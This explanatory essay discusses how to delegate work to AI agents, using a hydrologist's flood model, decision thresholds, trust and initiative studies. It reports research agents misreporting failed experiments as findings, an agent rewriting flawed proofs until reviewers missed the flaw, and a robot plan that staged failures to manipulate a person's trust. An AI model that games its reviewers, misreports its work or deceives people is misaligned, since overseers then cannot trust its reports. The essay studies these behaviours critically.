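Anyone deciding what to hand over will rarely have as much of the checking prepared in advance as Bun's developers did. They had spent years writing tests, and the old program defined the right behaviour in nearly every case. The hydrologist has one old flood to test against and no earlier two-dimensional model that she knows to be right. Her high-water marks might catch a gross error as reliably as Bun's tests did. But the wall may have to withstand a larger flood than the one that left those marks, just as the largest projects needed more filenames than Bun's tests used.

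### When only an expert can tell

Research questions often have neither a formal proof nor a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and powerful processors to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

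The agents did all the engineering. They repaired their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable prose. The researchers who wrote the original papers found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

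The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments and then presented the failures as findings. In one run, the agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect a change in its data, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "a huge leap". Even if the code ran without an error and every number was accurate, the experiments would not support that conclusion.

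The agents were generally more likely to fail when their work was harder to check. An agent finds out at once when a processor crashes and can try again, but it gets no such signal when a dataset is too narrow to support a conclusion. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process. But their reviews mixed the serious objections with many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool that was more lenient than the rest. Because both papers were poor, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or would reject every paper.

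Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each needed days of review by an expert who had spent months on the same questions. The papers' style added to the work. David Africa, one of the graders, found the paper he reviewed "dense and heavily hedged", to the point of hiding what the agent had done.

The sample is tiny, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar failings, which makes it less likely that a single model or its software explains the result, but the evidence is still early and covers only two systems.

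Bad work is also easier to judge than good work, because an expert can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw but must be satisfied that it has none before accepting it. The effort of grading these two papers may therefore understate the effort needed to confirm that a paper is good.

A project usually mixes work that a computer can check with work that only an expert can judge. The hydrologist might plan her checks of the flood model like this.

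| Part of the model | Cheapest useful check | Error that could survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Water balance in each run | A script compares inflow, outflow and storage | The sums are right for a town with the wrong buildings |
| Street roughness | Recovery of known values, then a match with the old marks | Unusual values make up for a mistake elsewhere |
| Openings in large buildings | Street photographs or a short walk | A gate is open in the photograph and shut during a flood |
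| Size of flood the wall must withstand | Independent judgement by another hydrologist | Both hydrologists learned the same doubtful assumption |

The checks take more work and become less conclusive from the top row to the bottom. This is a reason for people to hand the water balance over to the agent completely but estimate the size of the flood themselves, even if the agent seems equally good at both.

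### Showing the intermediate steps

People can judge some work much more easily if they see it in pieces. Google's AI co-mathematician, a system for mathematical research, tries to organise work this way. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coordinating agent first agrees a research question and goals with the user. It then divides the goals among other agents, which write up their results in a working paper.

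Margin notes in the paper give the source of a claim, such as an earlier publication or the user's own suggestion. If the reviewing agents cannot agree that an argument is sound, the system flags the passage for the user. The user normally sees a summary but can open any agent's detailed work. The system also keeps failed attempts.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, gave the system a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory. It returned a proof that one of its reviewing agents had marked as flawed. Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote up the corrected proof, and he revised and extended it. He would have had no reason to look further if the system had reported only that it failed, and he would have had to find the gap himself if it had presented a polished proof with no warning.

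Lackenby said that the system works best when the user knows the area. His expertise made the check easy, because he could go straight to one marked passage and recognise the missing step. Someone outside group theory would have seen the same warning but had little use for it.

The case studies come from Google, which selected successes and acknowledges that other users found the system less helpful. Nobody measured how much checking time the system saved. Zheng and colleagues also describe a worrying, though relatively rare, side effect of review. An agent that cannot repair a flawed argument may keep rewriting it until the reviewing agents no longer detect the flaw. People can also find the final version hard to untangle. The hydrologist should therefore ask to see the version that passed, along with the objections the reviewing agents raised in earlier rounds and how the agent answered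 them.

### Seeing and predicting what the agent does

The hydrologist cannot check every result, even with good tools, but two properties of the agent can reduce how much she needs to check. Observability means she can see what the agent is doing and what state the work is in. Predictability means she can tell in advance what the agent will do. Designers who use Johnson and colleagues' method ask about both.

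If the computer's own record lists every file that the agent changed overnight, the person checking its work can skip the rest. The record should be short enough to read, because even a complete log of forty thousand commands is practically useless to someone with an hour to spare.

A predictable agent is easier to check because each check applies to many cases. If the agent always treats asphalt the same way, she can examine three asphalt streets and learn a good deal about the other three hundred. She can test whether it is predictable by writing down what she expects for ten streets before opening the results, then examining the ones that surprise her. A predictable agent might still treat gravel badly every time, but a consistent error is easy to find and correct. If an agent treats identical streets differently for no apparent reason, she has to look at each one.

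Reading the agent's reasons may not tell her what it will do, because a machine's stated reasoning may not show what determines its behavior. The explanation is more text from the same model, and it can be fluent, relevant and even correct about the street while leaving out what produced the number.

Whether a reviewer needs to know the agent's real reason for a choice depends on what she wants to find out. Suppose the agent writes that a yard has a high roughness because it is gravel. She can check that against a photograph, and the gravel supports the value even if the agent actually chose it to match a high-water mark. But to predict what the agent will do with the next yard, she needs to know why it actually chose this value.

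An experiment can help her find it. She could give the agent the same yard twice, once with the original photograph and once with a photograph of asphalt, and keep everything else the same. If the value doesn't change, the photograph probably had little to do with it. She could then move the nearby high-water mark and see whether the value changes with it. She would learn more about the agent's habits from a few such trials than from a longer explanation.

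### How many choices to check

Suppose the hydrologist has time to examine 20 of the agent's modelling choices, and each has a 5% chance of being flawed, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If she never misses a flaw, she has about a 64% chance of finding at least one. If she catches only four flaws in five, that chance is about 56%.

If she found a flaw and fixed it, the model would probably still have others. If the agent made 200 such choices, an average of ten would be flawed. Her sample of 20 would contain one of those on average, leaving nine among the 180 she hadn't examined. A flaw in the sample is therefore mainly a reason to check more choices. A sample without flaws should reassure her only a little, because even at this error rate she would see no flaws more than a third of the time.

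The calculation changes if the flaws have a common cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent read the ground survey in the wrong units, which would spoil every choice. If she checked 20 choices, she would have a 5% chance of finding 20 flaws and a 95% chance of finding none. Checking one choice would be as good as checking 20, provided she could recognise the error in it.

She can get more out of 20 checks by choosing them well. A script could vary each choice across its plausible range and record how far the edge of the flood moves. Most choices would barely move it. She could examine the 15 that move it most and pick the other five at random, in case her idea of a plausible range was wrong. She should also vary the buildings and the street roughness together, since an error in one can hide an error in the other.

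None of this would detect a wrong framing that all the choices share. If the agent made every choice to reproduce the last flood, she could examine all 200 and find each one sound for that purpose, and the wall could still be in the wrong place.

To test the framing, she has to go back to the council's question. She could give a colleague that question and the original data, without the agent's model, and ask what they would settle first. The colleague might first ask how large a flood the wall must hold back. If that question doesn't appear in the agent's working notes, the hydrologist has found the problem in an hour, without opening the file of street values.

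## Deciding when the machine should act, ask or wait

The hydrologist checks the agent's choices after it has made them. The agent could also ask her before making a choice, but if it asked every time, she would have handed over very little. Even among the choices she has allowed it to make, only some are worth asking her about.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent finds several streets that the project file lists as asphalt but that look cobbled in the photographs. It could give them a rougher value, still within her range for paved streets, and rerun the scenarios. It could also ask her first, or leave the streets unchanged until she brings them up.

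### Weighing the three options

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how software could decide whether to act, ask or wait. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that used the email a user had just opened to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

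Horvitz gave a value to each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. The same reasoning works for a proposal that may be right or wrong, and it needs only three quantities. B is the benefit of acting instead of waiting when the proposal is right, L is the loss from acting instead of waiting when it is wrong, and p is the probability that it is right. If waiting counts as zero, the average value of acting is:

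pB − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(L + B), so above that threshold acting beats waiting.

Asking itself causes a loss, c. If the person always approves the right proposals and rejects the wrong ones, asking is worth pB − c on average. Asking is therefore better than acting when the expected loss it prevents, (1 − p)L, is greater than c, and better than waiting when the expected benefit, pB, is greater than c.

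If the agent is right about the cobbles, acting saves the hydrologist 60 minutes of correcting the streets and rerunning the model herself. Answering a question takes her 5 minutes. If the agent is wrong and its new runs have overwritten the old ones, she loses 180 minutes rebuilding them. If the agent kept a copy, she can undo the change in 10 minutes.

| What the agent should do | A mistake costs 180 minutes | A mistake costs 10 minutes |
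|---|---|---|
| Wait | Below 8% confidence | Below 8% confidence |
| Ask | From 8% to 97% | From 8% to 50% |
| Act | Above 97% | Above 50% |

The upper thresholds are 1 − 5/180 and 1 − 5/10. The lower one is 5/60 in both columns, because the loss from a mistake doesn't affect the choice between asking and waiting. If the agent could not ask, it should act above 75% confidence in the first case and above 14% in the second.

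An agent that is 90% sure about the cobbles in both cases should therefore ask in one and act in the other. The hydrologist can get it to act instead of asking by telling it to keep copies, which is much easier than finding a more accurate agent.

The values also depend on what the person is doing. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is deep in another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program can act when it is less sure. LookOut also allowed time for reading, because users spent longer on long messages before they turned to the calendar.

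The program could also do less than it had planned. When it couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it opened the calendar to the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, the flood agent could rerun a single scenario in a separate folder and show the hydrologist how far the water moves. A mistake there would do little harm, and she would have a result to look at when she answered.

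All of this applies only to actions the agent is authorised to take. An agent that followed the arithmetic alone could send its map to the council if it were sure enough the map was right, even though she has forbidden this.

### When the agent or the person is mistaken

The agent's estimate of p may be wrong. Suppose it reports 98% confidence in cases where it is right only 90% of the time. If it overwrites the old runs, its overconfidence will lead it to act, gaining an average of 36 minutes per case when asking would have gained 49. If it keeps copies, acting gains 53 minutes, so the overconfidence does no harm.

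High thresholds are also harder to test. By the same calculation used for the overnight tests, the hydrologist would need more than a hundred successes in a row to support the 97% threshold, but only five to support the 50% threshold.

Horvitz's p was easier to estimate because it was the probability that the user wanted the service. LookOut could learn from whether she then opened her calendar. The flood agent can learn in the same way whether the hydrologist approves of its changes, but not whether those changes are right.

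Her answers may also be wrong. If she is right nine times out of ten, whether the proposal is good or bad, and a mistake loses 180 minutes, the agent should act without asking when it is more than about 93% confident, instead of 97%. So the less reliable she is, the more the agent should decide alone. In the extreme case where she approves everything, asking her has the same result as acting, but it takes five minutes and leaves a record that makes it look as though somebody checked.

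Under a related rule in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should hand a decision to a fallible expert when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking. If the agent would be wrong about the cobbles 10% of the time and the hydrologist 4%, handing her the decision saves an average of 10.8 minutes, which is more than the 5 lost by asking. If the agent's error rate were 5%, it would save only 1.8. The rule is difficult to apply because someone has to know both error rates, and people often don't know which cases they are likely to get wrong.

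The same paper distinguishes handing over a decision from clarification, in which the agent keeps control and only asks for missing information. "Are these streets cobbled?" is a request for clarification, while "What roughness should I use?" hands over the decision. She may be very reliable on the first question, because she has walked there, but no more reliable than the agent on the second.

### When questions add up

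Forty questions at five minutes each would take the hydrologist more than three hours. That could still be worthwhile if each question prevented a larger loss, but later questions burden her more than early ones. They reach her when she is tired or has no time left, and they may delay something more important.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models under limits on how many questions they could ask. The models worked mainly on customer-service tasks, and another model played the user. The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. For example, a model doesn't need to ask a customer to confirm her only order, but it does need to ask about a replacement, because only she can approve it. When human judges compared conversations with equal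 numbers of questions, they agreed with this measure about which took more effort 75% of the time, excluding ties.

Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Having the agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers reduced that demand by another 13%.

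One of the comparison methods resembled Horvitz's rule, in that the agent weighed the information it expected from a question against a fixed penalty for asking. In customer service, this did not reduce the burden on the user. The attention cost was 30.7 on a 100-point scale, compared with 29.5 for agents that asked freely. A stricter threshold might have worked better, but the result shows that weighing each question separately doesn't guarantee a tolerable total burden.

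The simulated users never got tired or annoyed, so the experiment cannot show how much people would gain from fewer questions. Limiting questions is also risky, because an agent that has used them all has to carry on without asking. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations required by the service's policy from the limit. The hydrologist would need the same exemption for the buildings, the gravel yards and anything else she has told the agent to ask her about.

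The problem changes again when several agents work for one person, as they would if she also had agents working on a sewer survey and a grant application. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search the records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or queue a question for the person. If the agent finds the answer before the person gets to its question, it withdraws the question.

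An agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it works. Each failed search also makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that old council records describe the street surfaces, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the right record if it exists. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but after two failures the next has only a 10% chance.

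Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks questions by assessing each task separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system has the correct probability that each search will succeed, so it addresses scarce attention but not the mistakes described above.

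### When other people bear the loss

So far, we have measured B, L and c in minutes of the hydrologist's time. But if a wrong street value reaches the council's map, the people whose houses flood will lose far more than she does.

The rule can include their losses if someone estimates them. Suppose one such mistake in a thousand would get past every later check and cause damage equal to 10,000 hours of work. That adds an average of 600 minutes per mistake to the 180 she would lose herself. The threshold for acting without asking then rises from 97.2% to 99.4%, which lowers the acceptable error rate from one in 36 to about one in 160.

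Neither the agent nor the hydrologist has a good way to choose the figure. Asking her doesn't consult the people by the river either, so even a perfectly reliable answer about what she wants could be wrong for them. A customer lost a place in a gym queue this way when an agent gave its user exactly what he had asked for. Many people would also object to weighing a family's home against any number of minutes saved. For losses of that kind, a flat prohibition such as "do not contact the council" is safer than a figure, because an agent's confidence cannot outweigh it.

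### Choosing actions for their effect on trust

Under Horvitz's rule, the machine decides based on what its action will achieve now. It could also take into account how the action will affect the person's trust, and so what she will let it do later. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that plans this way.

The robot and a person clear a table that holds three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team scores 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the team scores nothing.

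This means the person applies the act-or-wait rule to the robot. Letting it move the glass brings a gain on average only if its chance of success is above 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. The threshold is 67% for the can and zero for a bottle. Someone who doubts the robot will therefore let it move the bottles but stop it from moving the glass.

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it treats trust as a hidden quantity between 1 and 7 and estimates it from what happens. The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people with more trust stepped in less, especially for the glass. The robot takes these changes into account and chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected total score. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) similarly treats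 trust as a hidden variable. The robot's handling of incidents changes the person's trust, which affects whether the person takes over.

Chen and colleagues compared their trust-aware robot, which moved the bottles first and the glass last, with one that ignored trust and moved the glass first. In an online experiment with 201 people, participants stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can when working with the trust-aware robot. With a real robot and 20 people, the reductions were 71% and 100%. The robot never failed in either experiment, so the team missed out on points every time someone stepped in.

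In a further simulation, where the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass, its best plan was instead to reach for the can first and see whether the person would step in. If the person didn't, the robot deliberately failed to pick up the bottles, so that the person would trust it less and step in to save the glass. This plan scored an average of −1.36, while a plan that maximized trust scored −1.65. The researchers had set only a small penalty for failing with the bottles, and they did not test the plan on people.

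The obvious objection is that the robot manipulates the person. Its deliberate failures work only if people do not expect the robot to deceive them, as Chen and colleagues assume. The staged failures look like clumsiness, and they improve the person's judgement about the glass by giving her a false belief about the bottles. If she found out, she would also have reason to doubt the robot's genuine failures and successes.

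Moving the bottles first is easier to defend. The successes are real, any order would affect trust somewhat, and a sensible new colleague also starts with easy jobs. Still, moving three plastic bottles is weak evidence that a robot can move a wine glass. This robot could move the glass, so the extra trust did no harm, but the same plan would build just as much trust in a robot that overestimated its ability or had the wrong objective.

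Chen and colleagues explain that their robotic arm could not talk, which left it few ways to warn anyone. The flood agent can write "I often misjudge gravel, so please check these yards", so it doesn't need to get a few streets wrong on purpose to show this. A reasonable test of a plan like that is whether it would still work if the agent explained it to the hydrologist. She would probably be content to hear that the agent had started with the easy streets so that she could see how it works. If it had sent her twenty easy approvals so that she would approve the twenty-first without checking, the plan would fail once it told her why.

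### What people regret handing over

The rule depends on how much harm a mistake would still do after any correction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) offer some evidence that people's preferences follow a similar pattern. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The tasks used made-up documents and a test email account. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5.

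| Task | Stakes, as the researchers set them | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing is missing | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

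People trusted the agent least with the email, and they wanted it to ask first far more than for any other task. The assignment had the highest stakes, but its ratings were close to those for the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdrew trust because the email was both irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone did not make them do so.

Horvitz's rule would lead us to expect this. A student who doubts the agent's choice of file can open it before submitting anything, so a mistake wastes only a minute, however much the grade matters. But she can't unsend a careless email, and the damage to her professor's opinion of her is hard to repair. Since that harm is large and looking at a draft takes a few seconds, the agent should ask before sending an email unless it is almost certain.

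But the study can't separate the effects of irreversibility and visibility, because only the email combined the two. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from poorer work. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first. The sample was small and came from one campus. The researchers suggest that less technical people would be even more cautious, but they did not test any.

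The students' comments fit the rule less easily. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk in the email task, including many who thought the email was adequate or good. One student wrote, "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning the user regrets that the agent went beyond what they would have authorised, even though it did the work well.

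The word "unauthorised" does not quite fit every case. The task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. The student had authorised sending the email in general, but wanted a second decision on whether to send that particular message.

The student may regret a good result because they judge the decision by what anyone knew when the agent sent the email. In the cobbles example, an agent that is right 90% of the time and overwrites the old runs does worse on average by acting than by asking, so the hydrologist could reasonably object even on a day when the agent happened to be right. Another possible explanation is that people value having the final say over what goes out in their name, whether or not it improves the result. The rule has no separate term for losing that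 say, although L could include it. Pochampally and colleagues' data fit both explanations.

A milder version of this regret appeared in the scheduling task. Eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, and one complained about not being told. Asking first would have been excessive, since they could delete the file in a second. A line in the agent's report would have dealt with the complaint with little effort, so for small, reversible actions the agent can act and then report what it did.

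What people say they want may differ from what they do. In Dizon and colleagues' experiment, undergraduates used an assistant about as often for deleting things as for reading them. Of the 20 OpenClaw students, 15 asked for better previews of the agent's actions and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts, but they gave these opinions after watching an email go out, when the danger was easy to see.

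### Surveys of what people would delegate

Surveys cover a wider range of tasks, but respondents only imagine handing them over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, asked people in the United States about 100 tasks, from diagnosing cancer to reading a bedtime story. Each person rated one task for motivation, difficulty, risk and trust, then chose among no AI, a person leading with AI help, an AI leading with a person's help, and full automation. One version of the survey was about doing the task oneself, and the other was about having an expert do it.

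Respondents most often wanted a person to lead with AI help, and none of the 100 tasks had an average rating that favoured full automation. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the machine's ability (0.52 in the personal survey and 0.59 in the expert one), followed by belief that it would protect the person's interests and share their values (0.48 and 0.52). The size of the harm from a failure had no significant correlation with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of tests. The two surveys had only 992 usable responses in total, about five per task in each survey, and people disagreed a great deal about the same task.

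Seven years later, agents can do many of the things that Lubars and Tan asked people to imagine. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each considered one scenario from each of nine areas of life and rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

The averages ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel. Respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to this preference with the others held constant.

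| One point higher on a five-point scale | Change in the amount of the task given to the AI |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | +0.47 |
| Wish for the AI to take a leading role in a team | +0.20 |
| Expected savings of money | +0.07 |
| Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling | −0.08 |
| Effect of the task on the well-being of people they care about | −0.02, not significant |

Trust had by far the strongest association, as in the earlier survey. Some of its strength may come from the method, because the same people answered all the questions in one sitting, and wanting an AI to lead is nearly the same as wanting it to do more. The figures also don't show that raising someone's trust would make her delegate more.

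In the rule's terms, people seem to give a lot of weight to p, the chance that the machine will get it right, and much less to the loss, L. The estimate for other people's well-being is precise enough to rule out an effect even a fifth as large as trust's. Yet L seemed to matter a lot to the students who had just watched an agent send an email. The surveys asked how much of a whole task the AI should do, while the loss often depends on a single step, such as pressing "send". Someone might let an agent do nearly all the work on a letter and still want to read it before the agent sends it.

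Some respondents to the newer survey described this arrangement. One wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and treat it as a recurring preference. But only 8.8% of the open-ended answers they could classify explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for a person. Other respondents may have taken such a check for granted or not thought of it, so the survey is better evidence that people want to share the work than that most would insist on a final check. The respondents were also unusually familiar with AI (about 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable), and the tasks were imagined, so none of them had to live with the results.

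The finding on fulfilment suggests that the arithmetic leaves out whether the hydrologist enjoys her work. B was 60 minutes because the agent would save her an hour, but that saving is not purely a benefit if she likes the work. Lubars and Tan's respondents wanted much more human involvement in reading bedtime stories than in scheduling an important business meeting, although they thought the meeting was riskier. If the hydrologist likes working out how water moves through a town, she may reasonably keep some of the modelling for herself, provided the town doesn't get a worse map as a result.

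### Being answerable for the result

The hydrologist will sign the report and have to explain any errors to the council. Suppose the agent is 90% sure about the cobbles and has kept the old runs. Under the rule, it should act, since a mistake would take only 10 minutes to undo. But if getting a street wrong would also mean spending two hours explaining to the council why nobody had looked at it, the loss to her, L, is 130 minutes. The agent should then ask unless it is more than 96% sure. At 90%, it would leave her a decision that it would make itself if L included only repair time.

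There is little direct evidence that people behave like this. Lubars and Tan asked whether someone would need to be held accountable if a task went wrong, but they didn't ask whether that person would be the respondent. In the expert survey, agreement was associated with slightly less delegation, but the correlation of −0.12 was not significant after correction, and they found no link in the personal survey. They also mention the opposite possibility, that people delegate partly to share the blame.

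Whether this kind of caution is good for the town depends on how the council assigns blame. If it blames her in proportion to the harm a mistake could do, her fear of blame makes her consider other people's losses, which she left out when she counted only her own time. But the council may be harsher about a machine's mistakes than about hers. Suppose the agent gets 3% of streets wrong and she gets 5% wrong, but the council would blame her twice as much for each of the agent's mistakes as for each of her own. She can then expect less blame if she does the streets herself, even though the town will get a less accurate map.

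She also has to be able to give reasons. If a resident asks why the wall stops short of his house, "the agent was 98% confident" is not an adequate answer, even if the agent was right. She needs to explain why the wall should withstand a flood of one size and not a larger one, and why the model is a fair guide to where the water would go. She can do that if she made those decisions, or if she understood the agent's reasons well enough to adopt them as her own. This justifies leaving a few planning decisions to her even though the agent might make them equally well. Her work on them would look like wasted effort under the rule, where a decision's value depends only on its outcome.

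The same argument doesn't require her to choose several thousand roughness values. Nobody is likely to ask why a particular lane has its value, and if somebody did, she could explain how she tested the agent, what range she allowed and which streets she checked. Approving every value without time to look at it would be worse, since she would take the blame for each one without real control over it.

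She can settle some of this with the council before the work starts. If its members agree that tests on known values, a fixed range and a check of the most influential streets are enough for the paved streets, she has less reason to do that work herself out of fear. They may also say they expect her to choose the size of the flood, however good the agent is.

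## How the lead changes hands as the work proceeds

Even if the hydrologist and the council agree beforehand on who decides what, the lead will keep changing hands. While she frames the problem, the agent mostly answers her questions. Once it starts fitting streets, she reads its messages between other jobs. Then the solver crashes for the fourth time on the same scenario, and one of them has to decide whether to use a coarser grid or look for a mistake in the survey. Her written statement covers some of these moments, but at others the lead passes in conversation, often without either party mentioning it.

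Walker and Whittaker (1990) explain in *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* that one participant seldom coordinates a whole shared plan, so control shifts when someone else takes over a subgoal. People manage these shifts with small signals such as a pause or an "okay". An agent that misreads these signals may take the lead when nobody has offered it.

### Cues that pass the lead

Chu-Carroll and Brown looked for such signals in dialogues where a manager and a partner playing a computer system planned rail shipments. They labelled who held the task initiative and who held the dialogue initiative in each of 1,042 turns. The manager held both in about 70% of turns. In another 26%, the manager kept the task initiative while the partner led the conversation, for example by pointing out that another engine was already using the track.

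They found eight kinds of cue. The examples here come from the flood project instead of the railway.

| What the speaker does | Example | Who should lead next |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up or claims the lead | "Any ideas?" or "Let me do the culverts" | The listener, or the speaker |
| Falls silent | She stops typing | The listener |
| Adds nothing new | "Okay" | The listener |
| Asks a question | "How long is a run?" or "Would a finer grid work?" | The speaker after a question of fact, the listener after a request to assess a plan |
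| Meets an obligation | She sends the list of buildings the agent asked for | The listener, who was leading before |
| Proposes something that can't work | "Run the March storm", when the file is empty | The listener |
| Proposes something inefficient | "Refit the whole town", when one street has changed | The listener |
| Proposes something ambiguous | "Use the latest survey", when there are two | The listener |

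Some cues, such as a mistake about a fact, pass only the dialogue initiative.

Their model keeps a score for each party and updates it after every turn, using a method called Dempster-Shafer theory. A cue can give some of its weight to one party and leave the rest uncommitted, so weak evidence for the listener doesn't count as evidence for the speaker. If the speaker's current score is s, the listener's is 1 − s, and a cue gives weight w to the listener, then:

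Listener's new score = (1 − s) / (1 − ws)

Suppose the hydrologist has a score of 0.7 and the agent 0.3, and she gives a cue with a weight of 0.35. The agent's score rises to 0.40, and she keeps the lead. A second cue of the same weight raises it to 0.504, and the lead passes to the agent, though neither cue would have been enough alone.

The model learns the weights from labelled dialogues. Every cue starts with no effect. When the model predicts the wrong leader, it shifts the weights of the cues in that turn towards the party who led, unless a cue has credit from earlier correct predictions. In the railway dialogues, the model correctly predicted who would hold the dialogue initiative next 87.8% of the time, compared with 74.9% for always predicting no change. For task initiative, the figures were 99.1% and 96.8%, because task initiative rarely changed hands.

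Despite those high averages, the model missed six of the eleven changes in task initiative that came after someone proposed an unworkable, inefficient or ambiguous action. These are the cues the hydrologist most wants the agent to catch, but a listener can spot them only by evaluating the proposal against what they know, which is much harder than recognising an "okay".

The easy cues can also mislead an agent with tools. If the hydrologist types "okay" under a long message about street roughness, she may mean only that she has read it, but by the conventions of conversation she has also invited the agent to go on. When two people are talking, silence suggests that the speaker has finished, but the hydrologist may be at lunch. A sensible precaution is to let weak cues pass only the dialogue initiative, so that the agent may explain or ask, and to require explicit words before it makes a task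 decision she hasn't already handed over.

### Who should lead each part

Cues indicate who is likely to lead next, but not who should lead. In *An Analysis of Initiative Selection in Collaborative Task-Oriented Discourse*, Guinn (1998) studied systems that pass the lead based on estimates of what each party knows. These systems follow the rule that whoever has the better chance of solving the current sub-problem should lead it.

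Suppose the model shows water pooling behind the railway embankment, where photographs of the old flood show dry ground. The cause might be a wrong ground level, a wrong storm time or a culvert missing from the survey. The agent can test the ground level and the timing in an hour. But if the hydrologist has walked through a culvert there, she can solve the problem by telling the agent about it, so she should lead.

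The agent doesn't know about her walk, and she may not know that the agent is looking at the embankment. Negotiation can help, because each learns from the other's reasons what the other knows. A single line can be enough, such as "I'd check the ground levels first, unless you know of a culvert." Guinn tested negotiation in simulations between computers, so the results don't show how well people report their own knowledge. The image-classification experiments suggested that people often misjudge what they know.

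The rule also takes the goal for granted. An agent may know more than anyone in the town about the mathematics of floods, and this still wouldn't entitle it to decide which houses the wall should protect. For the flood model, a reasonable pattern would be:

| State of the work | Who usually leads | What should move the lead | Trust the agent needs if it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | The hydrologist | She asks what she has overlooked | That it shares her aim |
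| Planning | The hydrologist, using the agent's proposals | She can explain each step and approves it | That its plan serves the aim as well as looking orderly |
| Execution | The agent | A result contradicts an assumption in the plan | That it is able and stays within its limits |
| Getting stuck | Whoever knows the missing fact | Further attempts teach nothing new | That it admits failure and doesn't work around a limit |
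| Checking | The hydrologist chooses the tests and the agent runs them | A test needs judgement as well as calculation | That it reports failed tests |
| Release | The hydrologist | Only her explicit approval | Very little, if it has no means of sending the map |

### From an agreed plan to action

In practice, people do most of the framing and planning. In Anthropic's data on coding, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

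From 2004, NASA used a program called MAPGEN to help plan each day's activities for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. It could automatically build an entire plan that respected the rovers' constraints. John Bresina and colleagues, who developed it, reported in 2005 that the mission's planners made little use of this ability. A complete plan was hard to understand when it arrived all at once, and the scientists' preferences were hard to write down as rules. The planners preferred to keep the lead, adding activities a few at a time or moving one and letting the software shift others to keep the plan valid.

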